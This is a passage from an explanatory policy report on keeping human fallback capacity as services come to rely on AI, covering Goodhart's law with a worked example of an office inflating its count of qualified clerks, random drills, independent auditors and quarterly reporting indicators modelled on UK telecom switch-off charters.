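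Even accurate measures can become unreliable when regulators attach rewards or penalties to them. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them for control.

Imagine an office with 60 clerks who can each decide 60 claims a day by hand, or 3,600 in total. Its regulator has noticed that offices with more qualified clerks cope better without AI, so it requires every office to have at least 100. The office gives 40 other employees a one-day online course and reports 100 qualified clerks, but the new ones can decide only ten claims a day each. The reported number of clerks has risen by 67%, while the number of claims the office could decide by hand has risen by only 11%, to 4,000 a day. The average per qualified clerk has fallen from 60 claims a day to 40, so the regulator's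 old estimate that 100 clerks can decide 6,000 claims a day is 50% too high.

An unannounced drill would expose this with little effort. If the regulator picked ten names at random from the list of 100, the chance of picking only experienced clerks would be about 1 in 230. The office might still train its staff on the kinds of claim that usually appear in drills, so the regulator should draw the claims at random too.

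Outside auditors help only if they don't depend on the organisation for their next contract. A regulator could choose them and recover the cost through a levy on the whole sector. The auditors could also use records that the AI never touches. Payroll data would show who still works at the office, and dated software records would show when the office last updated the old rules. Another advantage of the earliest measures is that they use such records, which are harder to distort than a manager's rating of readiness.

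### Nobody collects the full set

No public body appears to collect measures of AI share, outage cost, unaided staff performance, alternative suppliers and drill results for the same services. Moon and Boudreaux found no widely accepted metrics even for the broader loss of human decision-making. They suggest that organisations such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could include the proportion of humans in decision-making groups in their measures of AI risk.

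Financial regulators come closest to having measures that would warn in time. But the Financial Stability Board found that most of their reporting exercises were voluntary, so the firms with the most to hide may not take part. It also found that assessments of how critical an AI system is tended to rely on the firm's own judgement. The indicators it suggests for adoption and governance include use cases, patents and the degree of automated decision-making, but not a test of how well staff work without AI. Some authorities recommended asking only a few valuable questions, and one attributed its very high response rate to the simplicity of its survey.

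The telephone industry offers a practical model for collecting indicators regularly. Under the UK government's *Fixed Telecoms Modernisation Charter* (2026), companies agree to announce any switch-off at least 12 months before it begins. In a separate charter for the closure of 2G mobile networks, mobile operators have agreed with the UK government to report key indicators every quarter, including how many older phones remain in use.

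A regulator could ask hospitals, banks and utilities four questions every quarter: which manual processes or old programs they plan to retire, how many newcomers regularly do the work by hand, how many current staff took part in a drill in the past year, and how much of the normal service staff kept running during that drill. Twelve months' notice would be enough to save a bank's old rules from deletion, but too short for the benefits office, which needs two years to train a clerk. The notice period for closing a manual process should therefore be at least as long as the training needed to reopen it.
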